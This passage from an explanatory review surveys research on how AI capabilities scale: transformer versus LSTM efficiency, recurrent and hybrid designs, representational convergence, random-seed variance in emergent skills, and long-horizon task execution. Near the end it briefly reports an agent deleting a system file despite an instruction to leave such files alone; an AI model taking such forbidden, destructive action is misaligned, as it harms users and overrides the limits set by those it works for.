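| Rescaling each layer's input instead of its output | 1.87-fold |

If the separate estimates are multiplied together, including one for the switch from LSTM to transformer, a modern transformer should be 21.7 times as efficient as an LSTM. The measured figure at this small scale was 7.9. Gundlach and colleagues compare the problem to putting a Model T engine in a modern car. The car would run worse than the original Model T because the other parts no longer fit the engine, so the test would overestimate how much the newer engine had contributed. Even with generous allowances for better data and other changes they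 did not test, they could account for only about a 76-fold gain.

The researchers then trained transformers and LSTMs of various sizes to see whether the gains grew with scale. The transformers had about 1.6 to 29 million parameters and the LSTMs about 1.6 to 20.5 million, small enough that the final experiments took three days on eight graphics chips. As compute increased, a modern transformer and one with several parts restored to their 2017 form improved at nearly the same rate, while the LSTM improved more slowly. To reach a loss 3.4 above the estimated floor (the lowest loss any model could achieve on that text), the LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the modern transformer. To reach 2.5 above the floor, it needed 29 times as much. At the compute levels typical of leading models in 2017, the estimated gap is about 77-fold.

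### When a gain grows with compute

The growing gap follows from the shape of the two scaling laws. Suppose that training with the old method and compute C gives a loss of aC^−α above the floor, and that the new method gives bC^−β. The constants a and b set the height of each curve, and the exponents α and β set how fast the loss falls. Let C′ be the compute with which the new method matches the old one. Then:

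bC′^−β = aC^−α, so C′ = (b/a)^(1/β) · C^(α/β)

The compute-equivalent gain, f(C), is the old method's compute divided by the new method's:

f(C) = C/C′ = (a/b)^(1/β) · C^(1−α/β)

If the two exponents are equal, C drops out and the gain is the same at every scale. If β is larger than α, the gain grows with scale. For example, with α = 0.04 and β = 0.05, the power of C is 1 − 0.8 = 0.2, so 100 times more compute multiplies the gain by 100^0.2, or about 2.5.

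Gundlach and colleagues fitted scaling exponents of 0.067 for the LSTM and 0.093 for the modern transformer. With these exponents, the transformer's compute advantage grows as roughly the 0.28 power of the LSTM's compute, so 100 times more compute multiplies the advantage by about 3.6. This agrees with their measurements at two loss levels. The LSTM needs roughly 100 times more compute to get from the higher level to the lower one on the fitted curve, and the transformer's advantage grew from 7.9 times to 29 times between them, a factor of 3.7.

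A constant multiplier acts like a head start. Gundlach and colleagues use an estimate that leading developers increased their training compute about 4.1-fold a year. At that rate, a method that halves the compute needed brings every later result forward by about six months. If a method changes the exponent, the gap between it and the older method keeps widening as compute grows, though the difference may be hard to detect at first.

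But even a better exponent does not make the transformer strictly necessary. If both curves keep falling, the LSTM can reach any loss that the transformer reaches, though with much more compute. The transformer would be strictly necessary only if the LSTM's loss levelled off above a loss that the transformer can reach. No amount of compute would then be enough, and f(C) would be undefined. The LSTMs in these experiments closely followed a falling power law, but they were far too small to rule out a later plateau.

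### From small experiments to 2023

Gundlach and colleagues extended their curves to 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, their figure for a leading training run in 2023, and reconstructed a total gain of 3,360-fold over the LSTM. The move to early transformers contributed a factor of 352, and a better balance between model size and data contributed another 3.7. In 2020 researchers at OpenAI had advised developers to spend most of any extra compute on larger models, but in 2022 a team at DeepMind showed that data should grow just as fast as model size. The remaining changes contributed a factor of about 2.6. Because these gains multiply, their shares are calculated from logarithms, and the move to transformers and the better balance together account for 88% of the total.

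The reconstruction falls short of 22,000 by a factor of about 6.5. The gap might come from better data or from many small improvements that nobody tested. The historical estimate may also be too high. Gundlach and colleagues cite an argument that it is inflated about tenfold, because better methods and larger budgets tended to arrive together.

The fits start at 10^16 FLOP, and the reconstruction extrapolates them to about a million times that much compute. If the difference between the two exponents were 25% smaller or larger, with the curves held fixed at 10^16 FLOP, the total could be as low as 485 or as high as 35,860. The claim that two changes supplied most of the gain is much more reliable than the total.

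The choice of LSTM matters too. Gundlach and colleagues used one with a single layer, and training adjusted it over stretches of only 32 tokens at a time. They found that two layers did worse at these sizes, but they acknowledge that a wider search for good settings might narrow the gap. Researchers took years to learn how to scale transformers well, and nobody has put similar effort into LSTMs. Gundlach and colleagues also deliberately left out later recurrent designs, so their experiment compares the transformer with the recurrent networks it replaced. The best recurrent network anyone could build might do much better.

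### Recurrent networks return

Recent work suggests that architecture matters. In *xLSTM Scaling Laws*, Beck, Schweighofer and colleagues (2025) compared transformers with xLSTM, a redesigned LSTM that can process a whole passage in parallel during training. They trained 672 models of 80 million to 7 billion parameters, using up to 8.5 × 10^22 FLOP, which is beyond the point to which Gundlach and colleagues had to extrapolate. At every compute budget in the main comparison, xLSTM had a lower loss than the transformer. Its recurrent step takes less compute than attention, so the same compute budget can train a larger model.

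The two designs also improved at nearly the same rate. At roughly the best ratio of data to model size for transformers, the fitted exponents were 0.047 for xLSTM and 0.050 for the transformer. (These are lower than Gundlach and colleagues' exponents partly because Beck and colleagues did not subtract a floor from the loss.) If that small difference is real, the formula above implies that 100 times more compute would improve the transformer's relative position by a factor of only about 1.3. The study measured loss and did not test skills, and some of its authors, including Hochreiter, work at NXAI, which releases xLSTM. It is still strong evidence that a model does not need attention to scale well.

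Even the classic LSTM can do much better than its history suggests. In *ParaRNN*, Danieli, Rodríguez and colleagues (2025) trained LSTMs in parallel by treating all the steps of a passage as one large system of equations. Their method guesses every answer at once and then corrects the guesses together, which took three rounds in their models. It ran up to 665 times faster than working through the steps one by one. At about 7 billion parameters, the adapted LSTM reached a perplexity of 9.16, compared with 9.55 for a similar transformer. Perplexity measures how uncertain a model is about the next token, so lower is better. Mamba2 did best at 8.62. It is a state-space model, a type of recurrent network with a simpler update rule that makes parallel training easy.

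Danieli and colleagues simplified the internal connections of the 1997 LSTM to make the equations manageable. They also put it into a transformer in place of attention and kept most of the transformer's other parts. Those parts were some of the reason the LSTM caught up, so it is hard to say which part was the key innovation.

### Hybrids and the problem of recall

Recurrent models are weak at copying text and recalling details from it, as Merrill and colleagues note, because their fixed-size summary can't hold everything. *Physics of Language Models* (2026) reports that models with simplified recurrent layers retrieved facts stated in their input less reliably than transformers did. The test used about 4,000 tokens of background text, which is short by current standards. However, recurrent layers can keep track of something that changes step by step, such as the value of a variable as a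 program runs, which transformers have trouble doing.

Hybrid models combine recurrent layers with attention layers. Merrill and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter hybrid in which three of every four layers were recurrent, and compared it with Olmo 3, a transformer that was otherwise as similar as possible. The hybrid reached the same accuracy on MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge, with 49% fewer training tokens. It also scored higher on a standard test of long texts, with 76.9 at 64,000 tokens against the transformer's 70.9 when both used the same method of adapting to long inputs. Another method raised the hybrid's score to 85.0.

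To find out how the advantage changes with scale, they also trained smaller transformers, recurrent models and hybrids on identical data. The scaling exponents were statistically indistinguishable. When they set the exponents equal, the hybrid had a clearly lower coefficient on the part of the loss that depends on data, 83.7 against 94.9. By itself, that difference means the hybrid needs a little over half as much data to reduce that part of the loss to the same level. This saving is useful, but it is a constant factor that doesn't grow with scale. They project that the hybrid would have a slightly lower loss at 10^22 training FLOP, but the uncertainty range includes zero advantage.

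Other results also favour mixing. *Attention, Dynamic Wave and Hybrid Sequence Mixers in Language Models* (2026) reports that a hybrid with a small share of attention layers beat both pure designs in a controlled comparison at 8 billion parameters. Developers have trained a model with hundreds of billions of parameters that has only one full attention layer for every seven layers of a kind that needs less computation. But none of the hybrids in *Physics of Language Models* could reliably combine two facts to reach an answer, a task known as two-hop reasoning.

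Dependable recall therefore seems to require attention, or something that does the same job, though a model may need only a little of it. This could matter for dangerous capabilities. An AI system looking for a security flaw may have to connect two distant parts of a large program, and it will miss the flaw if it forgets the first part. A developer could partly make up for this with a scaffold that lets the model search the files again. None of these comparisons measured hacking, long-horizon planning or the ability to recognise a test, so we can only infer how far those skills depend on attention.

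### How independent are the rivals?

The similar exponents are weaker evidence of convergence than they would be if these designs had developed separately, because the designs are closely related. Merrill and colleagues trained theirs on the same text and kept most of the transformer's structure. The Chinese models Qwen3-Next and Qwen 3.5 use a version of the same recurrent layer. Researchers first introduced attention as an addition to recurrent networks, so hybrids are in some ways a return to an older design. The boundary between the families isn't sharp either. *A Provable Expressiveness Hierarchy in Hybrid Linear-Full Attention* (2026) proves that linear attention, a form of attention that needs less compute, can be rewritten as a recurrent network.

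Diffusion language models start with a passage in which the words are masked or scrambled and fill it in over several passes, instead of writing from left to right. Most of them still use transformer layers, so they are mainly evidence about whether the training task matters, rather than the architecture.

These comparisons are better evidence that a capability doesn't need a particular component than that it is convergent. Models can reach a low loss with little or no attention. But all of them had large amounts of human text, many stacked layers and a way to train in parallel, so the experiments can't show what would happen without those.

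### Do different networks learn the same things?

In *Convergent Evolution*, Fu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) studied how different models represent the numbers from 0 to 999. A model represents each token as a list of values. In every system they examined, these representations contained patterns that repeat every 2, 5 and 10 numbers. But the same patterns appear in a simple count of how often each number occurs in the training text, so they don't show that a model has learned anything useful about arithmetic.

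A better test is whether a simple classifier can work out a number's last digit from the model's representation of that number. On a scale where 0 is chance and 100 is perfect, the classifier scored 85 with a transformer and 78 with a modern recurrent model. With an LSTM trained on the same text, it scored close to 0, even though the LSTM's repeating patterns were stronger. Fu and colleagues then gave the LSTM residual connections, which add a layer's input to its output. With this feature, which transformers and modern recurrent models share, the LSTM could also learn a representation the classifier could use, without needing attention.

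The training data mattered just as much. When Fu and colleagues moved numbers between passages, so they no longer matched the words around them, the transformer's score fell from 85 to 29. When they replaced every number with a random one, preserving only how often each number appeared overall, the score fell to chance. The usable feature is therefore conditionally convergent, meaning that quite different networks learn it if the text links numbers to their contexts and the network has suitable connections.

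In 2024, Minyoung Huh and colleagues made a much broader claim, which they called the Platonic representation hypothesis. They argued that models' representations become more alike as the models become more capable, even if the models have different architectures or one learns from pictures and another from text. They suggested that this happens because all the models are approaching the same statistical description of the world. If they are right, scale would tend to erase the differences that come from design.

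*Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) found that larger models can look more alike for reasons unrelated to what they have learned. On many common similarity measures, two unrelated networks score above zero, and the score rises as their representations get longer. Researchers also tend to compare every layer of one model with every layer of the other and report the best match. Two 12-layer models have 144 pairs of layers to compare, while two 48-layer models have 2,304, so the deeper models are more likely to have a pair that matches well by chance.

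To correct for this, Gröger and colleagues repeatedly shuffled the test items, so that one model's representation of a dog might be paired with the other's representation of a bridge, and measured how similar the models appeared by chance. After the correction, most of the evidence for a shared overall structure disappeared, but the models still had similar neighbours for each item. If one model places dogs close to wolves, another tends to do so too, although the distances differ.

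Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, showed that correcting the best match over many layers can itself remove a trend, so they consider overall convergence an open question. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) calls the evidence for convergence "already overwhelming", but accepts that there is no consensus on what the models are converging towards.

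Some of the similarity between models may come from shared design. *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) reports that untrained transformers with random starting values were more alike than trained ones, with a similarity score of 0.864 compared with 0.612. Gröger and colleagues found this kind of score unreliable, so the exact figures deserve little weight. The trained models represented their inputs in similar ways but disagreed in their reasoning. Shared data also matters. *Global Divergence, Local Convergence* (2026) cites earlier work that found overlapping data sets and similar tasks to be the main causes of similarity between models.

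These findings give only modest support to the idea that dangerous skills come with scale regardless of design. Two models can both represent dogs as close to wolves even if neither can plan a month's work. Models with similar representations have also usually been trained on much the same text, which may explain the similarity.

### The hardware lottery

In the 2020 essay *The Hardware Lottery*, the computer scientist Sara Hooker argued that a research idea often wins because it suits the hardware and software available at the time, which can make it look better than its rivals when it is not. The main training method for neural networks, for example, was known decades before graphics chips developed for video games made it practical on a large scale.

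The transformer fits this account fairly well. Graphics chips do many operations at once, and a transformer can take advantage of this, while the original LSTM is idle most of the time because each step needs the result of the previous one. Danieli and colleagues removed much of this disadvantage with a better algorithm, and an adapted LSTM then matched a transformer. If someone had found their method in 2016, recurrent networks might have stayed in the lead longer.

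However, hardware can't directly explain the gap that Gundlach and colleagues measured, because they counted arithmetic operations, not hours. An LSTM that runs slowly on a chip doesn't use more operations as a result. Any effect of hardware would have to be indirect. Researchers improve the designs that are practical to train, so a design that suits current chips also gets years of tuning and components designed to work with it.

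Scale makes the lottery harder to correct. Researchers usually test new ideas on small models and give up on those that do badly, but a design with a better scaling exponent may start out behind and need much more compute to overtake the others. Gundlach and colleagues point out that such designs may exist unnoticed. The transformer showed an advantage in small experiments, but researchers would probably have dropped a design that needed a thousand times more compute to show one. The small number of successful architectures is therefore poor evidence that few others could work.

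## The same training run repeated with different random seeds

When researchers train the same model again with a new random seed, any difference in what the finished models can do comes from chance. They rarely do this with large models because each run is so expensive. The main experiments in *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* (2026), for example, use one run per setting, because one part of them alone consumed about 1.07 trillion tokens. Most graphs of skill against model size therefore show a single run at each size. Such graphs were the main evidence in a long dispute over whether AI skills appear suddenly.

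### Sudden skills and all-or-nothing scoring

*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay et al., 2022) calls a skill emergent if larger models have it and smaller ones don't, so that nobody could have predicted it by extrapolating from the smaller ones. On a test of short sums, versions of OpenAI's GPT-3 scored almost zero until training compute reached about 2 × 10^22 FLOP, when scores rose sharply. Google's LaMDA made the same jump at about 10^23 FLOP, so the threshold depended on more than the difficulty of arithmetic. Wei and colleagues noted that better data might lower the threshold.

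One of their cases is Word in Context, a test of whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. The largest GPT-3 did no better than guessing, and its developers suspected that the architecture or the training task was the cause. They suggested trying a model of similar size that reads text in both directions. But Google's PaLM later beat chance without that change, when Google scaled it up from 62 billion to 540 billion parameters.

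In *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023), Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo argued that most of these jumps came from how researchers scored the answers. Suppose a model gets each digit of an answer right with probability p, and a test gives credit only if all L digits are right. If the errors are independent, the expected score is p^L. With five digits, as p rises from 0.3 to 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9, the score rises from 0.2% to 3%, 17% and 59%, while the average number of correct digits rises evenly from 1.5 to 4.5.

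Schaeffer and colleagues rescored GPT-3's arithmetic by counting how many changes would turn each answer into the right one. Performance then improved steadily with model size, whereas the original scoring had shown a jump. With more test questions, even the small models scored above chance when only exactly right answers counted. More than 92% of the claimed emergent skills in BIG-Bench, a collection of over 200 tests, appeared under two scoring rules, neither of which gave partial credit.

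This is a good reason to distrust a jump on a graph, but all-or-nothing scoring is sometimes appropriate. Breaking into a computer network, for example, can take a long series of steps, and the attack fails if any one of them does. Some jumps also appear under a gradual measure. In *Quantifying Variance in Evaluation Benchmarks*, Madaan, Singh and colleagues (2024) trained a 13-billion-parameter model whose score on MMLU, a test of academic knowledge, rose suddenly after about 800 billion tokens, whether they counted correct answers or measured the probability the model gave to them. *Mechanism and Emergence of Stacked Attention Heads in Multi-Layer Transformers* (2024) describes a retrieval task that no transformer can solve with fewer than a certain number of layers, which is a real threshold under any scoring rule.

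### Hundreds of runs at each size

Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, studied the variation between runs, which both sides had mostly left out. They trained small transformers to add numbers and to count, using 200 seeds at each model size for addition and 250 for counting. The addition models were trained on lengths of up to 35 and tested on a length of 40, and the counting models were trained on lengths of up to 30 and tested on 60. At many sizes, the runs fell into two clusters, with few in between. Some had learned a method that worked on the longer problems, and others had not.

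Clusters like these can make a graph jump when the chance of a successful run has changed only a little. Suppose successful runs score 90% and failed runs 5%, and a larger model raises the share of successes from 40% to 60%. The average over all runs rises from 39% to 56%, but the most common result jumps from 5% to 90%. A researcher who trains one model at each size has a 36% chance of seeing that jump and a 16% chance of seeing the larger model do far worse. Zhao and colleagues found both jumps and smooth curves in their data, depending on the seed.

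The runs still fell into two groups when the researchers replaced strict scoring with a gradual measure, the loss on whichever token of each answer a model predicted worst. So the discontinuity was real for each model and not a product of strict scoring, although the probability of success changed smoothly over most of the range.

The chance of success did not always change smoothly with size. Counting models with only one layer were nearly perfect at the lengths they were trained on but always failed at longer ones, however wide the researchers made them. Models with more layers sometimes succeeded. Counting beyond the trained length therefore requires enough layers, and whether a model that has them succeeds depends on the random seed. Larger models usually succeed more often, but when Zhao and colleagues widened four-layer counting models, the share of successful runs fell for a while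 before it rose. The successful runs kept improving throughout.

Larger models don't always give more consistent results across seeds. In another experiment, models had to turn sentences such as "My unicorn who doesn't sing does move" into questions. The correct rule moves the main auxiliary verb to the front ("Does my unicorn who doesn't sing move?"), while a simpler rule moves whichever auxiliary comes first. The practice questions fitted both rules, but other training sentences favoured one or the other. When 90% of those sentences favoured the correct rule, three-layer models mostly scored around 70% on questions that distinguish the two. Most six-layer models scored 100%, but some scored 0% because they had learned to apply the wrong rule consistently. All the six-layer models would have looked equally good on questions like the ones in training.

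### Resetting the top of a language model

Pretraining a large model hundreds of times is too expensive, so Zhao and colleagues started with finished models from Alibaba's Qwen2.5 family. They replaced the weights in the last attention layer and the output layer with random numbers, then trained the whole network further on mixtures of news text and MMLU questions. With the 0.5-billion-parameter model, they repeated this 80 times for each mixture.

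| Share of MMLU questions in the data | Scores of the 80 runs on MMLU |
|---|---|
| 5% | mostly near 0% |
| 10% | one cluster near 0%, another at 25% or more |
| over 20% | all around 25% or above |

MMLU offers four answers per question, so guessing gives 25%. A score near zero means the model failed to produce a valid answer. The two clusters therefore mainly separate runs that learned the test's format from runs that didn't, and only some of the successful runs recovered much of the original model's knowledge. The split appeared in the loss as well as the score. The 1.5-billion-parameter model, trained on the 10% mixture, consistently reached the guessing level or better, so a larger model had much the same effect as more relevant data.

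This experiment repeated only the last part of training. All 80 runs started with the same lower layers, taken from one original pretraining run, and the models were relearning something the original could already do. Chance can evidently decide whether a network learns to use knowledge it already has, but these runs don't show how much 80 pretraining runs from scratch would differ.

### The moment a skill arrives

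Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, studied complete reruns of Pythia, a family of openly published transformers. Van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues (2025), in *PolyPythias*, had trained nine extra versions at each of five sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters, which made ten seeds per size, and had saved copies throughout training. Baherwani and colleagues checked when each model first got the right next token in a few simple tasks, such as repeating a string it had just read. Some of the small models never learned to do this, but at 160 million and 410 million parameters, all ten models at each size did. Larger models learned sooner on average, though models of the same size learned at very different times.

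Ten successes out of ten are compatible with a true success rate as low as about 74%, at the usual 95% confidence level. The result also rests on a single example of the repetition task. In a later check with several examples, only seven of the ten largest models got every one right. Most models with around 124 million parameters failed at a harder skill, identifying who was receiving something in a sentence that had named both the giver and the receiver.

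To find out what changes when a model gains a skill, the researchers compared the last saved copy without the skill to the first copy with it, saved at most 1,000 training steps later. A transformer contains many attention heads, each of which sets how much weight to put on each earlier token. The researchers ran the later copy on a prompt and recorded every head's attention weights. Then they ran the earlier copy on the same prompt, replaced one head's attention weights at a time with the recorded ones, and measured how much this raised the probability of the right answer.

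Transferring the weights of the 16 most influential heads together closed most of the gap between the two copies. In the repetition task, one head had learned to attend to the previous token and another to the part of the text to be copied, and the model needed both. The rest of the earlier network could already use these patterns. A few hundred steps before the skill appeared, a test for it would have found nothing, even though only a small part was missing.

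### A task that suits another architecture

Baherwani and colleagues also built artificial tasks to study what makes an attention pattern hard to learn. In one, a model reads 16 random bits and has to produce 16 new ones. Each new bit depends on three of the originals, and is 1 if an odd number of them are 1. The hard part is finding the right three. Transformers made no progress for long periods and then learned the output bits suddenly, one at a time, in an order that varied with the seed. When the researchers steered the attention towards the right bits, the models learned almost immediately.

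MLP-Mixer, a 2021 design without attention, combines information from different positions using the same learned weights for every input. On the 16-bit task it learned about ten times as efficiently as the transformer. With 32 bits it still made progress, while the transformer and five recurrent designs made none. So the transformer's difficulty came from its architecture as well as from the task. Transformers with 8 or 12 layers failed at the 16-bit problem that a one-layer model could solve, so adding layers did not help.

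The ranking reversed on a different task, where each cell in a row changes according to its neighbours and the model has to infer the rule from earlier rows. A transformer can learn to attend to neighbouring cells once and apply this at every position, whereas MLP-Mixer, which did worse, has to learn it separately for each position. There is no reason to expect one architecture to raise the odds of every skill.

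More attention heads helped on both tasks, possibly because each head is another chance to find the right pattern. *Why Larger Models Learn More* (2026) cites a similar theoretical explanation for the benefit of width in general, which is that a wider network is more likely to start with some features that happen to suit the task. If this is right, scale helps partly by providing more attempts within a single run.

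### Chancy for one run, likely for ten

When a skill depends partly on luck, whether it appears also depends on how many models people train. Suppose each training run has a 0.2 probability of producing a model with the skill. The chance that ten independent runs all miss it is 0.8^10, or about 0.11, so the chance that at least one produces it is about 0.89. If ten developers each trained one model, any given developer would probably not see the skill, but at least one of the ten very likely would. A developer who found no trace of the skill in one model could reasonably expect the next to lack it too, but would have a one-in-five chance of being wrong even with an identical recipe.

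Real training runs are not independent, because leading models share much of their data and design. This can greatly reduce the chance that at least one run produces a given skill. Suppose the skill requires a feature that the data shared by all ten developers has an even chance of containing. If the data has the feature, each run succeeds with probability 0.4, and if it doesn't, none can. Any single run still has a 0.2 chance overall, but the chance of at least one success in ten is about 0.50, compared with 0.89 if the runs were independent.

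Other connections between runs have the opposite effect. Developers restart runs that go badly and keep the versions that do well, and once one model has a useful skill, others can learn from its outputs. If developers want a skill, one successful run may be enough for it to spread to other models.

Some runs also share most of their training. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025) describes how the Allen Institute for AI repeated the last stage of training from the same starting point, with the data in a different order each time, and then averaged the resulting models. It ran this stage three times for the 7-billion-parameter model and four times each for the 13-billion and 32-billion models. *Olmo 3* (2025) reports two such runs for a later 32-billion-parameter model. The purpose was to improve the models, but these runs are also partial replays at a scale where complete ones are rare.

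Repeating only the later part of a training run understates the role of chance. In *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models*, Ravanbakhsh, Nitchi and Ngo (2026) measured how much the predictions of separately trained models differ, and found that the difference shrinks in a regular way as the models share more training before they branch.

A restart can also test one suspected cause while holding random variation constant. *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence* (2026) repeated this late stage for a 1-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model, keeping the official order of the data and changing only chosen passages.

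### From small models to leading ones

The evidence for clusters comes mostly from very small models, and studies of whole benchmarks find less variation between seeds. Van der Wal and colleagues found that average accuracy varied little between seeds. Only two of their 50 runs stood out, both of them 410-million-parameter models whose loss spiked suddenly during training. *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale* (2025) reports that models also go through similar phases of learning despite differences in design. Madaan and colleagues trained ten 7-billion-parameter models that differed only in their starting values. On HellaSwag, which tests whether a model can choose the most likely continuation of a passage, the models averaged 70.1% with a standard deviation of about 0.1 percentage points.

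Runs with similar average scores can still behave differently. Van der Wal and colleagues measured how well seeds agreed on individual answers and found agreement of only about 0.5, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. In *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale*, three seeds had average scores between 54.0 and 54.5, but the training method under study slightly lowered scores on a grammar test with one seed and raised them with another. *Physics of Language Models* reports large differences in accuracy among eight runs of a 1.3-billion-parameter model, even when the order of the data stayed the same.

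We can also learn little from Madaan and colleagues' ten models about what happens near a threshold. After 210 billion tokens, all of them still scored no better than guessing on the standard form of MMLU, well short of the point where the 13-billion-parameter model's score jumped. They did better, at about 37%, when the researchers compared the probabilities of the answers' full text instead of asking for a letter. As in the Qwen2.5 experiment, the models had some of the knowledge before they could answer in the required format.

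The random seed seems to matter less as models grow, but its effect shrinks slowly. In *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025) tracked training runs with five different seeds at each Pythia size. The larger models' predictions diverged early in training and later became more alike, but the smallest models' predictions never converged again. On rare words, even the larger models' predictions could end up further apart than at the start. In the model families that Ravanbakhsh and colleagues studied, making a model ten times larger reduced disagreement between seeds by only about 17% to 37%. Disagreement was greater on specialised material, such as chess games and computer-checked proofs. Hacking and laboratory biology are also specialised, so seeds may matter more for them than average scores suggest.

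Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026) found in *Small-Scale Experiments* that small models are much more sensitive than larger ones to training settings such as the learning rate. At 4 million parameters, only 7.9% of the settings they tried came close to the best result, compared with 28.1% at 134 million. Some failures in tiny models may therefore reflect poor settings for that size, so a success rate measured in them should not be applied directly to a large model.

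Lourie and colleagues also rely on earlier evidence that models trained on the same data to the same loss have the same skills. That may hold for most skills most of the time but is doubtful near a threshold. In the Qwen2.5 experiment, losses on ordinary training text formed a single smooth cluster, while MMLU results split into two.

Luck may still matter for leading models in post-training, because developers use it to add difficult skills to networks that have already learned a great deal. In *Reinforcement Learning for Symbolic Equation Solving* (2026), some runs learned to solve several kinds of equation, while others got stuck on the easiest kind, which made up at least 85% of their solutions. With a modified training method, six of eight runs avoided getting stuck. *Below the Noise Floor* (2026) found that runs split into similar groups when a 1.5-billion-parameter model was trained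 to imitate another, but it used only three to six seeds per setting and about 700 training examples. Neither experiment is close to the scale of leading models.

The small-model results make it likely that a leading model would acquire elementary skills such as repeating text under almost any seed. They are much weaker evidence about skills at the edge of what current models can do, where the probability of acquiring a skill may again be far from both 0 and 1. Baherwani and colleagues leave open whether their findings extend to larger models and more sophisticated skills. Developers who already repeat the last stage of training and average the resulting copies could learn something about this with little extra work by first testing each copy for dangerous skills.

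## Long-horizon planning

A long-horizon task takes many actions in sequence, and the later actions depend on the earlier ones. Debugging a large program and breaking into a company's network are both examples. An AI system that could keep up such work for days without help would be more useful, and more dangerous, than one that only answers questions. People usually call this ability long-horizon planning, but it also includes carrying out the plan and noticing and recovering when something goes wrong. A model can be good at some of these and bad at others.

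In *The Horizon Gap*, a survey of 1,547 papers, Chen, Wang and Qu (2026) warn against confusing a task's horizon with how much text a model can read at once, or with whether a system remembers anything between sessions. A model that can read only a little at a time may still complete a long task if its scaffold summarises the work so far.

### From step accuracy to task length

The best argument that planning comes with scale is a short piece of arithmetic. Suppose a model gets each step of a task right with probability p, this probability never changes, and a single mistake ruins the task. The chance of completing H steps is then p^H, the same formula that explained why all-or-nothing scores on sums can jump. To find the length that the model completes with probability s, set p^H equal to s and take logarithms of both sides:

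H = ln(s)/ln(p)

| Accuracy per step | Steps completed half the time | Steps completed 80% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | about 7 | about 2 |
| 99% | 69 | 22 |
| 99.9% | 693 | 223 |
| 99.99% | 6,931 | 2,231 |

When mistakes are rare, the length of task a model can complete at a given success rate is roughly inversely proportional to its error rate per step, so halving the error rate doubles the length. A rise in step accuracy from 99% to 99.9% would look trivial on a test of single steps, but it lets the model complete tasks about ten times longer. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, conclude that short tests can make progress seem to be slowing when it isn't. Task length can double at regular intervals even while each gain in step accuracy is smaller than the one before.

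Larger models make fewer mistakes at most things. If the formula holds, any large enough model should complete longer tasks, whatever its design and even if nobody has taught it to plan. How quickly task length grows with scale depends on how quickly errors fall. If ten times more compute removed only a fifth of a model's errors, the model could complete tasks only a quarter longer.

Sinha and colleagues offer the formula as an illustration, because real models break its assumptions. Some mistakes can be corrected, and a model that fixed nine out of ten of its errors would get as far with 99% step accuracy as a model that fixed none would get with 99.9%. Step accuracy can also change during a task. The formula also leaves out planning. A model that can't work out the next step will fail, however carefully it carried out the earlier ones.

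### Carrying out a plan

Sinha and colleagues designed an experiment to measure execution alone, so the models never had to decide what to do next or recall a fact from training. They gave each model a dictionary that matched common five-letter words with whole numbers from −99 to 99. At each turn they named one word, and the model had to look up its number, add it to a running total and report the result.

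The researchers tested Qwen3 models with 4 to 32 billion parameters and Google's Gemma3 models with 4 to 27 billion, and told them to answer without showing intermediate steps. All but the smallest model in each family got the first turn right almost every time. Yet even the best model, the largest Qwen3, had made a mistake in more than half of its tasks within 15 turns. At a constant accuracy of 99% per turn, it would have taken 69 turns to reach that point.

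Larger models lasted much longer on the task than smaller ones, and the benefit did not appear to shrink with size, although the study tested at most four sizes from any one family, too few to fit a scaling law. Combining several answers from the same model did not reproduce the gain. This is good evidence that the capability comes with scale, because the task gave larger models no chance to benefit from knowing more or planning better.

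The models also became less accurate as a task went on. The researchers counted a turn as correct if the model had properly updated its previous total, even if that total was already wrong, so the decline did not come just from carrying old mistakes forward. To find the cause, they rewrote the record of the model's earlier answers to contain a chosen share of errors, then measured its accuracy at turn 100. With an error-free record, models of more than 200 billion parameters were still nearly perfect, but their accuracy fell as the share of errors rose.

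Making models larger did not prevent this effect, which Sinha and colleagues call self-conditioning. They suggest that it comes from pretraining, which teaches a model to continue a text in the most likely way, so a model continuing a record full of mistakes tends to make another.

Reasoning before answering helped. Some Qwen3 models are trained with reinforcement learning to write out their working first, and their accuracy at turn 100 stayed the same even when every earlier answer in the record was wrong. The training may have made them aim for the right answer instead of a likely continuation. Their earlier working is also deleted after each turn, which may make them approach each new turn more independently. Removing old turns from the record, which a scaffold can do without any retraining, also helped models that did not reason. Telling models to check their answers did not solve the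 problem.

Reasoning made an even bigger difference when the researchers named many words in a single turn. They looked for the largest number of words a model could add up correctly at least 80% of the time. Without writing out their working, two very large models, DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2, managed no more than six. DeepSeek-R1, a version of V3 trained to reason, managed over 100, and OpenAI's GPT-5 managed 2,176. V3 and R1 are the same size, so scale cannot explain the difference. Architecture may matter too, because Qwen3-Next, which mixes recurrent layers with attention, did better than some larger models that use attention alone.

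Keeping a running total is far simpler than real work, and the experiment did not measure whether models can notice a mistake and undo it. But Sinha and colleagues also found self-conditioning in more realistic tests, including one involving online shopping.

In *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?*, Wang, Bai and colleagues (2026) collected more than 3,100 attempts at tasks involving websites, operating systems, databases and simulated robots, and lengthened the tasks by adding subtasks. Success held steady or fell slowly at first, then collapsed. With a constant error rate per step, the biggest losses would have come at the start, although the number of steps may not have grown evenly with each added subtask. Many failures came from bad plans or from forgetting. One agent deleted a system file even though the instruction to leave such files alone was still in the text it could read.

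Wang and colleagues conclude that larger models alone are unlikely to fix these problems. Their data can't establish that, because the main comparison was between GPT-5-mini and Claude 4 Sonnet, which come from different companies and differ in much more than size.

### Learning to make a plan

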